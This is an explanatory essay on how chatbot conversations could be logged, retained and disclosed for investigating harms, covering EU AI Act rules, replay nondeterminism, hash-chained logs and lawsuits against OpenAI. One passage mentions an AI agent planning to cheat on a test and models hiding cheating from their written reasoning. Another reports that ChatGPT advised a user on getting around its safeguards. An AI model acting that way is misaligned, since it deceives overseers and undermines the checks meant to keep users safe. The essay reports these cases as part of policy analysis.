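Ezell and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal for what investigators need. They wrote it for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping or writing software, but most of it also applies to chatbots. They divide the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors, such as training data or a faulty system prompt, are present before the conversation begins. Contextual factors include unclear instructions and misleading web pages. "Cognitive errors" are visible failures in handling the task, such as overlooking an important message. The researchers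 stress that this term doesn't imply a humanlike mind.

The paper then matches each group to the information that could confirm or rule it out. It recommends that developers store the complete inputs and outputs of every component, including filters that check a reply before the user sees it. Incident reports could contain redacted versions, while investigators could ask for the full logs. This makes complete logging easier to accept, because a company doesn't have to put everything it keeps in its reports. Developers should also keep change logs that show what was different about a new version.

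Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must be relevant to identifying risks and major changes, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to monitoring by organizations that use the system. The requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Neither annex covers ordinary conversational chatbots, but a chatbot built to screen job applicants could fall under Annex III.

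Article 12 lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. For other high-risk systems, it sets the purpose of the log but doesn't list its fields. The biometric logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. A chatbot company could log the equivalent of all four and still have no record of the system prompt or memory notes.

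The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers what AI systems should be able to log and how to structure the information. Its published scope is general and does not mention chatbots. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists the standard as a final draft, the last stage before publication, while *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, already dates it 2026. The European version is due in June 2027, according to iTeh's *Artificial intelligence*. The German engineering association VDE explains that a draft European standard meant to support the AI Act refers to ISO/IEC 24970.

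*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, argues that even a good technical log can miss the cause of a failure. It focuses on high-risk work that people and AI do together, where things go wrong because nobody is sure who should check what or because a misunderstanding goes uncorrected. Chat logs have the same weakness. They can show that a user answered "ok" after four seconds, but not whether the user had read the whole reply.

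### Why a replay can't replace the log

Investigators can't rely on running a conversation again to reproduce a harmful reply. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the product usually picks one at random, favoring the more likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply to a particular message once in 200 attempts. If an investigator replays the message 100 times, there is a 61% chance (0.995 to the power of 100) that the harmful reply never appears. Failing to reproduce the reply is therefore weak evidence that the user didn't receive it.

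Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a commercial service may answer the same prompt differently even with the temperature set to zero. That setting should remove chance, because the model then always takes the most probable token.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much the hardware matters by giving four small models the same math and programming problems on 12 setups, with random sampling turned off. The setups differed in chip type, number of chips and batch size, which is how many requests the system processes together. On one set of competition math problems, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the setups.

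The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. With another setup, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have" instead and continued from there. More precise arithmetic almost eliminated the differences, but it takes more memory, and an investigator can't apply it to a conversation that has already happened.

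*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such variation hardly affects tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 but matters for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A replay may therefore match the original well in stock phrases but differ where two answers were about equally likely.

Companies also change their products and withdraw models. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that companies alter the software behind their models without notice, which changes the output, and advises researchers to archive the original replies. ChatGPT moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 between Ms. A's two episodes. Ezell and colleagues say a reconstruction may need the same model version and software environment, which an outsider can't get without the company's help.

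Long conversations are also hard to replay, because if the chatbot's second reply differs from the original, the user's recorded third message responds to something the chatbot didn't say in the replay. Investigators can avoid this by restoring the original conversation before each reply they test, but they still need the log to do that. Once the log shows which reply the user got, a replay can help estimate how likely that reply was.

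### Screenshots, exports and server logs as proof

A screenshot is the easiest record to make and one of the easiest to fake, because anyone with a web browser can change the words on a page before taking the picture. A genuine screenshot can still show details missing from other records, such as a warning banner above a reply or an answer that disappeared halfway through.

A user's export is better evidence of the wording because it comes from the company's servers. But anyone can edit the file once the user has downloaded it. If the user still has the account, a second export could reveal any changes.

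The company's server log can contain far more than the user's phone or export, and the user can't edit it. But the company decides what the log contains, and it may be the defendant in a lawsuit. If the phone, the export and the server log all show the same message with the same timestamp, forgery is unlikely. If they differ, investigators can look for the reason, which may be harmless, such as a regenerated reply.

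A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents, can show whether anyone has altered the file. With the common method SHA-256, "hello" gives a string that begins with 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins with 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. If a family's lawyer records the hash of an export on the day of the download, anyone can later check whether the file has changed. In American federal courts, Rule of Evidence 902(14) allows a qualified person to certify a copy of electronic data, usually by comparing hashes, without testifying about it at trial.

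For a log, each entry can include the hash of the one before:

*hash of entry 212 = H(contents of entry 212 + hash of entry 211)*

Here *H* is the hash function. If someone changes entry 50, its hash changes, so entry 51 and everything after it no longer match. Deleting an entry also breaks the chain. The company could still recalculate the whole chain after a change, so it should regularly give the latest hash to an outside body, which wouldn't see any messages. Very short messages need random text added before hashing, because otherwise anyone could calculate the hash of "yes" and recognize it.

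A hash can't show that an entry was accurate when the company wrote it, or that the company logged everything. If the company never logged a filter's decisions, the hash chain will still appear intact.

### A proposed minimum record

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls the analysis of AI incidents "nascent", and there seems to be no standard for what a chatbot should log. One sensible proposal is to store enough with every reply to reconstruct the model's input, what the user saw and what the company did. The table shows such a record for the invented reply "Yes, do it tonight", sent to a woman who wanted to tell her partner Mark that she was moving out. She wrote about his drinking in turn 171.

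| Proposed field | Invented entry | What a reviewer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Turn 212, in answer to turn 211 | Which message the chatbot answered |
| Reply | "Yes, do it tonight." | The exact wording |
| Time | 14 October, 02:41 UTC (7:41 p.m. on 13 October for the user) | She could still act that evening |
| Model and settings | Build of 2 October, temperature 0.8 | Which other conversations to compare |
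| System prompt | Version 118 | Which instructions applied |
| Memory supplied | "Has a sister nearby" | Memory didn't mention Mark |
| Earlier turns supplied | 181–211 in full; 1–180 as the summary "User plans to move out and is unsure when" | The model's input left out Mark's drinking |
| Files and tools | None | The advice didn't come from a web page |
| Display | First version, shown in full, not regenerated | She saw this reply and didn't ask for another |
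| Safety flags | None for turns 211–212 | Safety software didn't react to this exchange |
| Reviews and account actions | None before the reply | No employee had stepped in |
| Hash | Hash of this entry and of the one before | Whether anyone changed the entry later |

With this record, the summary looks like the most likely cause. The user had told the chatbot that Mark scared her, but the product condensed 180 turns into one sentence that left out the danger. A reviewer would then check whether the safety software had flagged the message at turn 171. If it had, the company had a warning that its product failed to pass on. The reply is also partly to blame, because even with only the short summary, the chatbot could have asked whether moving out that night was safe.

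The company could store each version of the system prompt once and refer to it by number in the log entries, as long as it never deleted a version that an entry still used. It could store uploaded files the same way and identify them by their hashes.

### A fuller record for serious incidents

For serious incidents, the proposal would add the exact text the model received, including any reminders the product inserted, and any reasoning the model wrote before replying. The record would also include the safety software's scores and versions, the random seed (the number that starts the random sampling), human reviewers' notes and any product changes from the preceding weeks. The company would preserve a working copy of the model, or at least give investigators secure access to one.

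Logging at this level should begin when the safety software raises a serious alert, or when the company learns of a death, a grave injury or a credible threat linked to a conversation. The record of earlier replies will then be less complete, because the company can't recover data it never stored, such as the model's written reasoning.

The minimum record should cover every conversation that the company stores, including those its safety software didn't flag. Logging only flagged conversations would be cheaper and would leave the others less exposed, but the log would then have the least information about conversations where the software missed a danger. Those misses are among the failures that an incident review most needs to find.

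### Secrets, cost and privacy

Companies have good reason to limit who sees their system prompts and safety settings, which may be trade secrets and could help people get around the safeguards. But this is a weak reason not to store them. A log entry can identify a prompt as "version 118" without revealing its text, and a court can read the text in private. Anthropic already publishes some of its prompts, so not every company treats all of them as secret.

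The storage needed depends mostly on how a company saves the data. Suppose a user receives 10,000 replies and the model gets 128,000 tokens of text for each one. At about four characters per token, saving the full input every time would take about 5 gigabytes. If the company instead saves each message once and lists which earlier turns the model received for each reply, the text takes about 30 megabytes, assuming a message and its reply average 3,000 characters together. Images and audio would add much more, and even small amounts add up across hundreds of millions of users. But OpenAI and Anthropic already supply detailed logs to business customers, so they wouldn't have to build a logging system from scratch.

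A company may also be reluctant to create evidence against itself. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from keeping thorough records. If logging stays voluntary, a careful company could give plaintiffs more evidence than a careless one does, which is a strong argument for legally requiring the minimum record.

Privacy is the most serious objection. A safety flag may be a guess that someone is suicidal, and a memory note may mention an illness or an affair. These are often more revealing than any single message, and they can be wrong. A thief, an employer or a spouse's divorce lawyer could misuse them. The proposal should therefore cover only flags and notes that the product already produces, and a company shouldn't run new software on users' chats just to fill in the log. The company could store flags apart from the messages, under stricter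 access rules, and delete both on a fixed schedule, but any record it keeps could still leak.

A log of a model's written reasoning can be revealing. For example, one of OpenAI's agents wrote out a plan to cheat on a test by skipping part of it. But Ezell and colleagues caution that written reasoning doesn't always reflect the process that produced the answer. They also cite an experiment showing that penalizing models in training for writing about cheating could lead them to hide it. If companies expected courts to read this text, they might be tempted to train their models to write reasoning that looks harmless, which would make the reasoning less useful for catching real faults. A line such as "the user may be in danger, but I will continue" is a good reason to examine the reply and test the model on similar messages, but it doesn't prove that the model knowingly ignored a danger. Nor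 can we conclude that a model failed to detect a danger because its reasoning never mentions one.

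## How long records should be kept

Even a detailed log is useless if the company deletes it before anyone asks for it. But the longer the company keeps a log, the greater the risk that it will hurt the person it describes.

### Late discovery and private talk

Harm linked to a chatbot often comes to light months after the conversation. The only person who knew about the chats may be dead, and relatives may not find out about them until they unlock a phone. Lawsuits can come later still. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother in August 2025, and her estate sued in December. California generally gives families two years to file a wrongful death claim.

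Users may also delete the most important conversations first. Someone ashamed of having written about suicide may delete that chat and keep the ones about homework, and someone planning violence has an obvious reason to delete theirs. Relatives can't copy the system record from a phone, so it is lost if the company deletes it.

Keeping records also creates risks for the many people who come to no harm. In a May 2025 court brief, OpenAI (2025) listed household budgets, wedding vows and confidential business plans among the things people write with ChatGPT, and argued that users share such details because they control what happens to the information. Thieves can steal a stored conversation, and a court can order the company to hand it over in a dispute that has nothing to do with the user. Only deleting the conversation fully protects against both. Long retention could plausibly make people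 less safe too, though this effect has not been measured. A man who expects his words to stay on a server for years may not mention that he wants to die, and then the chatbot can't suggest help.

Companies that argue for privacy also choose how much data they collect. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, says in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data, and that companies shouldn't keep data longer than they need it.

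For most conversations, the privacy argument outweighs the argument for keeping records. The argument for keeping records is much stronger in a few cases, but nobody can reliably identify them on the day of the conversation.

### What companies keep now

OpenAI keeps ordinary ChatGPT chats until the user deletes them, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. A deleted chat disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI may keep the chat longer for security or legal reasons, or if it has already separated the chat from the user's identity. It may keep temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

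Deleting an account has the same effect as deleting the chats in it. A family that deletes a dead son's account to stop the monthly charge could therefore unknowingly cause the record to be erased a few weeks later.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* also gives 30 days for deleting a chat from the company's storage. If users allow Anthropic to train models on their chats, it may keep de-identified copies for up to five years. When its software flags a chat as violating the usage policy, Anthropic keeps the messages for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. The company could therefore have a score for as long as five years with no messages to check it against. The two- and seven-year periods apply only to chats flagged as violations, and a user who tells Claude they feel hopeless may not have violated the policy.

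According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google keeps ordinary chats for 18 months by default, and users can change this to 3 or 36 months. In the March 2025 version of its privacy page, Google (2025) explained that it kept chats for up to 72 hours even when the user had turned activity storage off. If human reviewers had read a chat, Google kept it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deleted the original. Such a copy may help Google improve Gemini, but a family would find it very hard to locate.

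Some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI never stores their prompts or the replies. If a companion app has such an agreement, its developer may hold the only copy of a conversation. Anthropic tried to limit this for its most capable models by keeping their inputs and outputs for 30 days on every platform, starting in June 2026, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Business customers objected, and Anthropic dropped the requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

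### What the law requires

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organizations that use such systems. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. The logging requirement and both of these articles take effect in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and none of them covers ordinary chatbots.

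Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. The GDPR sets no fixed number of days. People can demand that a company erase their data, but the company may refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim or if EU or national law requires it to keep the data. People who need their data for a legal claim can also ask a company to store it but stop using it, which is similar to a legal hold. The GDPR doesn't protect the data of the dead, though member states may make their own rules.

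American federal law mostly deals with evidence after someone has lost it. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies only if three things are true:

- The party should have preserved the electronic information because it was in a lawsuit or should have anticipated one.
- It lost the information because it failed to take reasonable steps.
- Nobody can restore the information or replace it from another source.

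If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order measures no stronger than necessary to cure that harm. Only if the party that lost the information intended to deprive the other side of it may the judge tell jurors to presume that it was unfavorable to that party, or decide the case against that party.

Suppose a company deletes a user's chats on its normal schedule and learns of his death two months later. It has probably broken no duty, because it had no reason to expect a lawsuit. If it carelessly deletes them after his family's lawyer has written to it, the family can ask the court to remedy the loss, but not to presume that the lost chats were unfavorable to the company. The company could also argue that the messages on his phone replace the lost ones. That argument wouldn't cover memory notes and safety flags, which were never on the phone.

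The Raine case is in a California court, where state law protects a party that loses electronic evidence through the routine, good-faith operation of its systems. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a California appeals court held that this protection ends once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, not merely possible.

Some laws let an official stop deletion before there is a lawsuit. American investigators can require a provider of electronic communication or remote computing services to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek a court order to read them. In Britain, a 2025 amendment to the Online Safety Act lets a coroner investigating a child's death have the communications regulator, Ofcom, order online services to keep the child's data, normally for a year. A coroner's request can still arrive after a company has deleted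 data. In February 2026 the government proposed making preservation the normal response to a child's death unless online activity was clearly irrelevant. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for social media and search engines, and Ofcom said in 2024 that the Act covers only some chatbots, such as those that search several websites.

California's law on companion chatbots has been in force since January 2026. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, without identifying anyone. The law sets no period for keeping the conversations that led to those referrals, so it will produce more counts like those both sides cite in the Raine case.

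### *New York Times v. OpenAI*

The largest legal fight over chatbot records is about copyright. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news organizations followed. They wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, so they sought its logs. In January 2025 they asked Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, to make OpenAI keep all of them. She refused, but asked whether the company could set deleted chats aside or anonymize them.

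By May, Wang had no satisfactory answer. Her *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI objected that it already had tens of billions of conversations and that the deleted ones would add nothing. Wang responded with a hypothetical user who gets past the newspaper's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the chats, which would leave the remaining chats unrepresentative. Wang's second *Order* (2025) repeats this answer. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that in June the district judge, Sidney Stein, called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats for this reason.

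Neither judge had evidence that many people did this. OpenAI pointed out that by the plaintiffs' own estimate, only 0.006% of the data might be relevant, and compared the order to forbidding every Gmail user to delete email because someone might have copied an article. It offered instead to preserve the accounts of users whom the plaintiffs could link to relevant replies. It also offered two random samples, one with and one without the chats it would normally delete, so that experts could check whether they differed. The samples were a good idea because they would have tested the assumption behind the order, but the news organizations rejected the proposal.

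OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025 under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to preserve future chats from accounts linked to a list of website domains. In *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the stored data.

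Meanwhile the parties argued over a sample of conversations. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million. These dated from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded temporary and deleted chats (Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025)). Wang thought the smaller number, the removal of identifying details and a confidentiality order protected users well enough (Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026)). Stein upheld her order in January 2026.

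The users in the sample had no part in the lawsuit, but their chats still went to the plaintiffs' lawyers. This is the best real example of the privacy argument, which is that anything a company keeps to investigate harm is also available to the next copyright plaintiff.

In July 2026 the news organizations asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the logs. The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (2026) alleges that since the lawsuit began, OpenAI deleted billions of consumer chats and compressed tens of billions more into an unsearchable form. It also alleges that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order, including some selected for the sample. OpenAI had to replace more than a million of the selected chats, and another 731,402 because of a "processing error". The sample it delivered had over 19 billion redactions,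 nearly a thousand per conversation. Wang called it unusable, and OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions the next month.

The news organizations want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to accept as proved that the logs show substantial copying. They also want jurors to hear that OpenAI deleted billions of logs. They argue that the loss harmed them and that OpenAI intended it. A finding of intent would allow the court to impose the harsher sanctions in Rule 37(e).

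These are the plaintiffs' claims, and the court doesn't appear to have ruled yet. OpenAI replied in August that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history" and to win without proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The early deletions look like weaker evidence of intent, since users requested many of them and OpenAI had promised to carry them out. The loss of selected conversations after an explicit order would be much harder to excuse.

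An inquiry into a death needs one person's complete chats under his name, whereas these plaintiffs needed a fair sample of everyone's chats and didn't need names. A de-identified sample of 20 million would be useless to the dead man's family even if it included his conversations. A hold on his account would serve them far better and would expose no one else except people he had written about.

### Two recorders that regulators lengthened

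Accident investigators have faced a similar problem with recorders that overwrite their own data. A cockpit voice recorder on an American airliner traditionally kept only the last two hours of sound. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland. The plane landed safely, but nobody stopped the recorder in time, and it recorded over the audio of the blowout.

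The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, had already asked for 25 hours of recording in 2018. In one case behind that request, an Air Canada jet nearly landed on a San Francisco taxiway where four airliners were waiting. The plane flew again before investigators secured the recorder. Europe has required 25 hours on large new aircraft since 2021, and Congress required it for American airliners in 2024, allowing six years to refit existing ones. Twenty-five hours covers a very long flight and leaves time to realize that something serious happened.

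Cars have event data recorders, which continuously overwrite a few seconds of speed, braking and steering data and save the latest data when a crash occurs. In December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration adopted a rule that lengthened the recording period before a crash from 5 to 20 seconds. Research for the agency had found that five seconds was often too short to capture the driver's first attempt to avoid the collision.

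A chatbot company that deletes conversations quickly risks losing evidence in two ways. A family may take weeks to find the chats, and by then they could be gone, just as the cockpit recorder lost the event because people noticed too late. The first reply that went wrong may also be months older than the last, so the remaining record could miss how the problem began, as the car recorder did.

A crash automatically stops a car's recorder from erasing its data, so 20 seconds of recording can be enough. Someone has to cut the power to stop a cockpit recorder from erasing, and people may forget, so regulators required a longer recording. A chatbot company could keep much less if it had a reliable trigger for saving records.

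Neither regulator chose to keep everything, even though pilots reveal far less about their private lives at work than people do to a chatbot. Access to cockpit recordings is also tightly restricted.

### The cost of space

Storage is cheap enough that its cost shouldn't determine how long records are kept. The 19 people in Moore and others' study of delusional spirals had 391,562 messages. At about 1,000 characters per message and one byte per character, that comes to about 392 megabytes, or 21 megabytes per person. An inexpensive memory stick can hold many times the total.

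If a billion people each had a history that long, the text would fill about 21 million gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, roughly what cloud companies charge, storing it would cost a little over $400,000 a month. Most people write much less than those 19 did. Images, backups and the system record would add to the bill, but a company of OpenAI's size could pay it.

Retrieving records can cost more than storing them. In the copyright case, an OpenAI employee estimated the engineering time and computing costs of retrieving, decompressing and de-identifying millions of archived chats. But an incident review needs only one user's records, and if a hold begins early, the company can set those records aside before archiving them.

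### A proposed retention standard

The proposal is to keep little by default and make it easy to stop deletion quickly. Users would keep their visible chats as long as they liked. The company would keep the system record for each reply for six months, matching the minimum in the EU AI Act, and then delete it. If a user deleted a chat, the company would delete the messages and their system record after 30 days. Temporary chats would have the same 30-day limit. The company would delete each safety score no later than the messages it describes.

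Certain events would trigger a hold:

| Event | Who may trigger the hold | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The user reports being harmed | The user or a legal representative | Two years, unless the user ends it sooner |
| The user dies or is gravely injured | A close relative, executor, doctor or coroner, or the company itself | Two years |
| Someone else is hurt or credibly threatened | That person, their family or lawyer, or the police | 90 days, or longer if a court agrees |
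| A trained employee confirms a serious safety alert | The company | Six months, for that conversation only |
| A lawsuit or official inquiry begins or becomes likely | A court, a regulator or anyone involved in the case | Until it ends |

The two-year period matches California's deadline for wrongful death claims. Records are held for less time when the injured person is a third party, because the user may be alive, innocent and unwilling to have them kept.

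A software alert alone shouldn't freeze an account's records. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each alert led to a two-year hold, the company would soon have an archive of its users' most desperate messages. Employees couldn't review that many alerts, so they would have to start with the most serious ones.

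A hold would cover the messages, the system record, anything already waiting for deletion, and the shared items that the record refers to, such as the system prompt and the model version. The company would move the data to a separate store, tell the user, if alive, unless that would endanger someone, and complete any requested deletion when the hold ended. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* draws similar lessons from the copyright case about setting data aside instead of destroying it, limiting the hold to particular groups, and setting an end to the hold.

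Triggering a hold wouldn't give anyone the right to read the chats, so it is safer to let relatives do it without a judge, though a jealous ex-husband could still do so by pretending to be worried. The company could start the hold on the day of the request and drop it after 30 days if it received no evidence, such as a death certificate or a hospital letter. It would need a public address for requests and would have to confirm each one in writing, so that it couldn't later claim it hadn't known.

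Adam Raine's case shows why how soon a hold is requested matters more than how long records are kept. If his parents had asked for a hold in the week of his death in April 2025, the system record would have reached back to October 2024, before the first of the 74 hotline warnings. Without a hold, it would have reached back only to February by the time they sued in August.

The 30-day standard would still lose some evidence. If a woman deletes a conversation and dies five weeks later, neither her family nor the company can get it back. A 90-day limit would save more of these chats, but it would also triple the time that every other user's deleted chats stay exposed. Thirty days is the better choice unless research shows that families often miss that deadline by a few weeks. Companies could help answer this by publishing how many hold requests arrive too late.

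## Who should see the record, and what a published excerpt should disclose

A hold preserves a record but does not determine who may read it. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California had to decide whether the public could read a school shooter's conversations with ChatGPT.

### The Tumbler Ridge ruling

In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her account the previous June after she described scenes of gun violence. Employees discussed telling the police but decided not to, and she opened a second account. Survivors, victims' relatives and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for a blanket order sealing Van Rootselaar's chats, but Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused, according to *U.S.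 judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

American courts presume that the public may read what the parties file. To seal a document that bears on the main dispute, a party has to give specific, compelling reasons that outweigh the public's interest in access. *Apple Inc. v. Rivos Inc* (2024), an unrelated decision from the same court, illustrates this test. Protecting a trade secret can justify sealing, but the risk that a document will embarrass a party or expose it to more lawsuits is not enough by itself. A weaker test covers evidence attached to motions that barely relate to the main dispute, but Corley applied the stricter one.

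OpenAI relied partly on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that generally stops companies from disclosing messages they carry or store for the public. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), she also found that OpenAI had not shown it was unable to consent to disclosure. The Act allows disclosure if the recipient of a message consents, and OpenAI may count as the recipient because its own product answers the message, whereas an email company carries it to somebody else. Corley decided only that OpenAI had failed to prove its point, so another company could still argue it better.

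The argument from Canadian privacy law also failed. Corley called OpenAI's reference to it "vague" and noted that in more than a month no person or public body in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. The absence of claims seems the weakest part of her reasoning, because the person with the most private information in the chats was dead, and living people mentioned in them may not have known that they were.

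OpenAI's third reason was the continuing police investigation. But the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. Corley added that a blanket order made little sense when the press had already published many of the messages.

She allowed two narrow kinds of redaction that the plaintiffs had requested, one for practical guidance on making weapons or explosives and one for references to living third parties. She refused their request to remove potential sexual content involving a minor. Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT that she was a minor with mental health problems, and how it responded is central to the lawsuits. Removing that content would have hidden much of what the public needs to judge ChatGPT's responses, though publishing it exposes some very private material.

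News reports disagree about what Corley ordered released on 8 December. The Canadian Press describes a release of the chat logs without the passages on weapons. Bot Mutiny, which links to the order, says the plaintiffs were to file their amended complaints and some briefs publicly that day. The complete logs, an exhibit to one of the complaints, would stay sealed while the parties argued about redactions, with 7 days to discuss them and 14 to file a motion. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) gives the same schedule. The more detailed account is probably right, so the public would first see the passages that the plaintiffs' lawyers had picked. *Here's what to know about revelations in latest Tumbler Ridge court documents* (The Canadian Press, 2026) was already reporting details of the conversations from the filings on 8 December.

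According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI has responded by accusing the plaintiffs of quoting selectively, and says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures don't show how many of her requests ChatGPT should have refused. The magazine Mother Jones has reported that ChatGPT advised her on getting around its safeguards. If she reworded a request after a refusal and then got an answer, the refusal would still count toward the 1,800.

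OpenAI also says she complained about a newer version of ChatGPT, wrote that she would use another AI model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by over 90%. If she did switch, another company has the later conversations, and even the complete history of both her ChatGPT accounts would leave out some of what chatbots told her in the last months.

### A New York subpoena

Six months earlier, a New York judge had protected a user's chats. In *Assini v Hayward* (2026), a lending company, its founder and others were suing the company's former president, John Recchio, who represented himself and used ChatGPT to prepare his case. The plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI, which was not a party to the lawsuit, for the prompts, uploads and replies he had used to prepare his court papers. They also asked for every prompt that mentioned them or the case.

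Justice Rhonda Fischer quashed the subpoena on 4 June. New York law protects material prepared solely because of a lawsuit, unless the other side has a substantial need for it and can't get the equivalent without undue hardship. Fischer adopted the reasoning of a federal court in Colorado, which accepted that AI companies collect users' data but held that this "does not eliminate all expectations of privacy".

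*Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (The Law Reporters, 2026) reports that Recchio welcomed the ruling and said lawsuits should not become "a back door into private AI records". But Fischer relied on the rule that protects lawsuit preparation, which would not protect a user who had told ChatGPT about his despair. The plaintiffs plan to appeal, and other courts have set different limits on what is protected. *Client AI use can sink work product protection* (Costello and Tierney, 2026) reports that less than two weeks after the ruling, a Massachusetts judge ordered the production of documents that a plaintiff's romantic partner had made with ChatGPT.

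The New York and California rulings are compatible. Fischer had to decide whether an opponent could see private chats, while Corley had to decide whether the public could read chats that the parties already had. Recchio's chats were notes for his legal papers, whereas the lawsuits over Van Rootselaar's chats are about the chats themselves, and nobody can decide whether ChatGPT's replies were wrong without reading them.

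### Who has a claim to see the chats

Users have the strongest claim to their own chats, and some object even to reviewers the company hires. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. No court has ruled on the allegation. In another privacy case, OpenAI argues that the plaintiff accepted terms under which users' prompts may go to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

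This seems to conflict with OpenAI's claim in the Tumbler Ridge cases that the law restricts disclosure of a user's chats. Both can be true, because a user who agrees that a contractor may check a reply hasn't agreed that a newspaper may print it. Still, a company that interprets users' consent broadly to let its own reviewers read chats shouldn't interpret it narrowly when its opponents ask to read them.

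After a user dies, parents who can unlock the phone, as Adam Raine's did, may find the messages without asking anyone. If an executor needs the company's help, access depends on state law. Most American states, including California, have adopted a version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act. Under this model law, an executor can generally get the contents of electronic communications only if the dead person had agreed or a court orders it. The executor can usually get other digital files unless the person had forbidden it. If the user left no instructions, the company's terms of service can also limit access.

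The model law's definition of a protected communication depends on which services the Stored Communications Act covers. Courts have not settled whether the Act covers chatbots. If they decide it doesn't, executors might be able to use the easier rule that applies to other digital files. The details vary by state.

A family trying to learn why someone died has a strong claim to see the person's chats, but that claim doesn't automatically extend to everything the person wrote. A son may have told a chatbot things about his parents that he never wanted them to read. The simplest remedy is for chatbot companies to ask users, as some email providers do, who should get their chats if they die.

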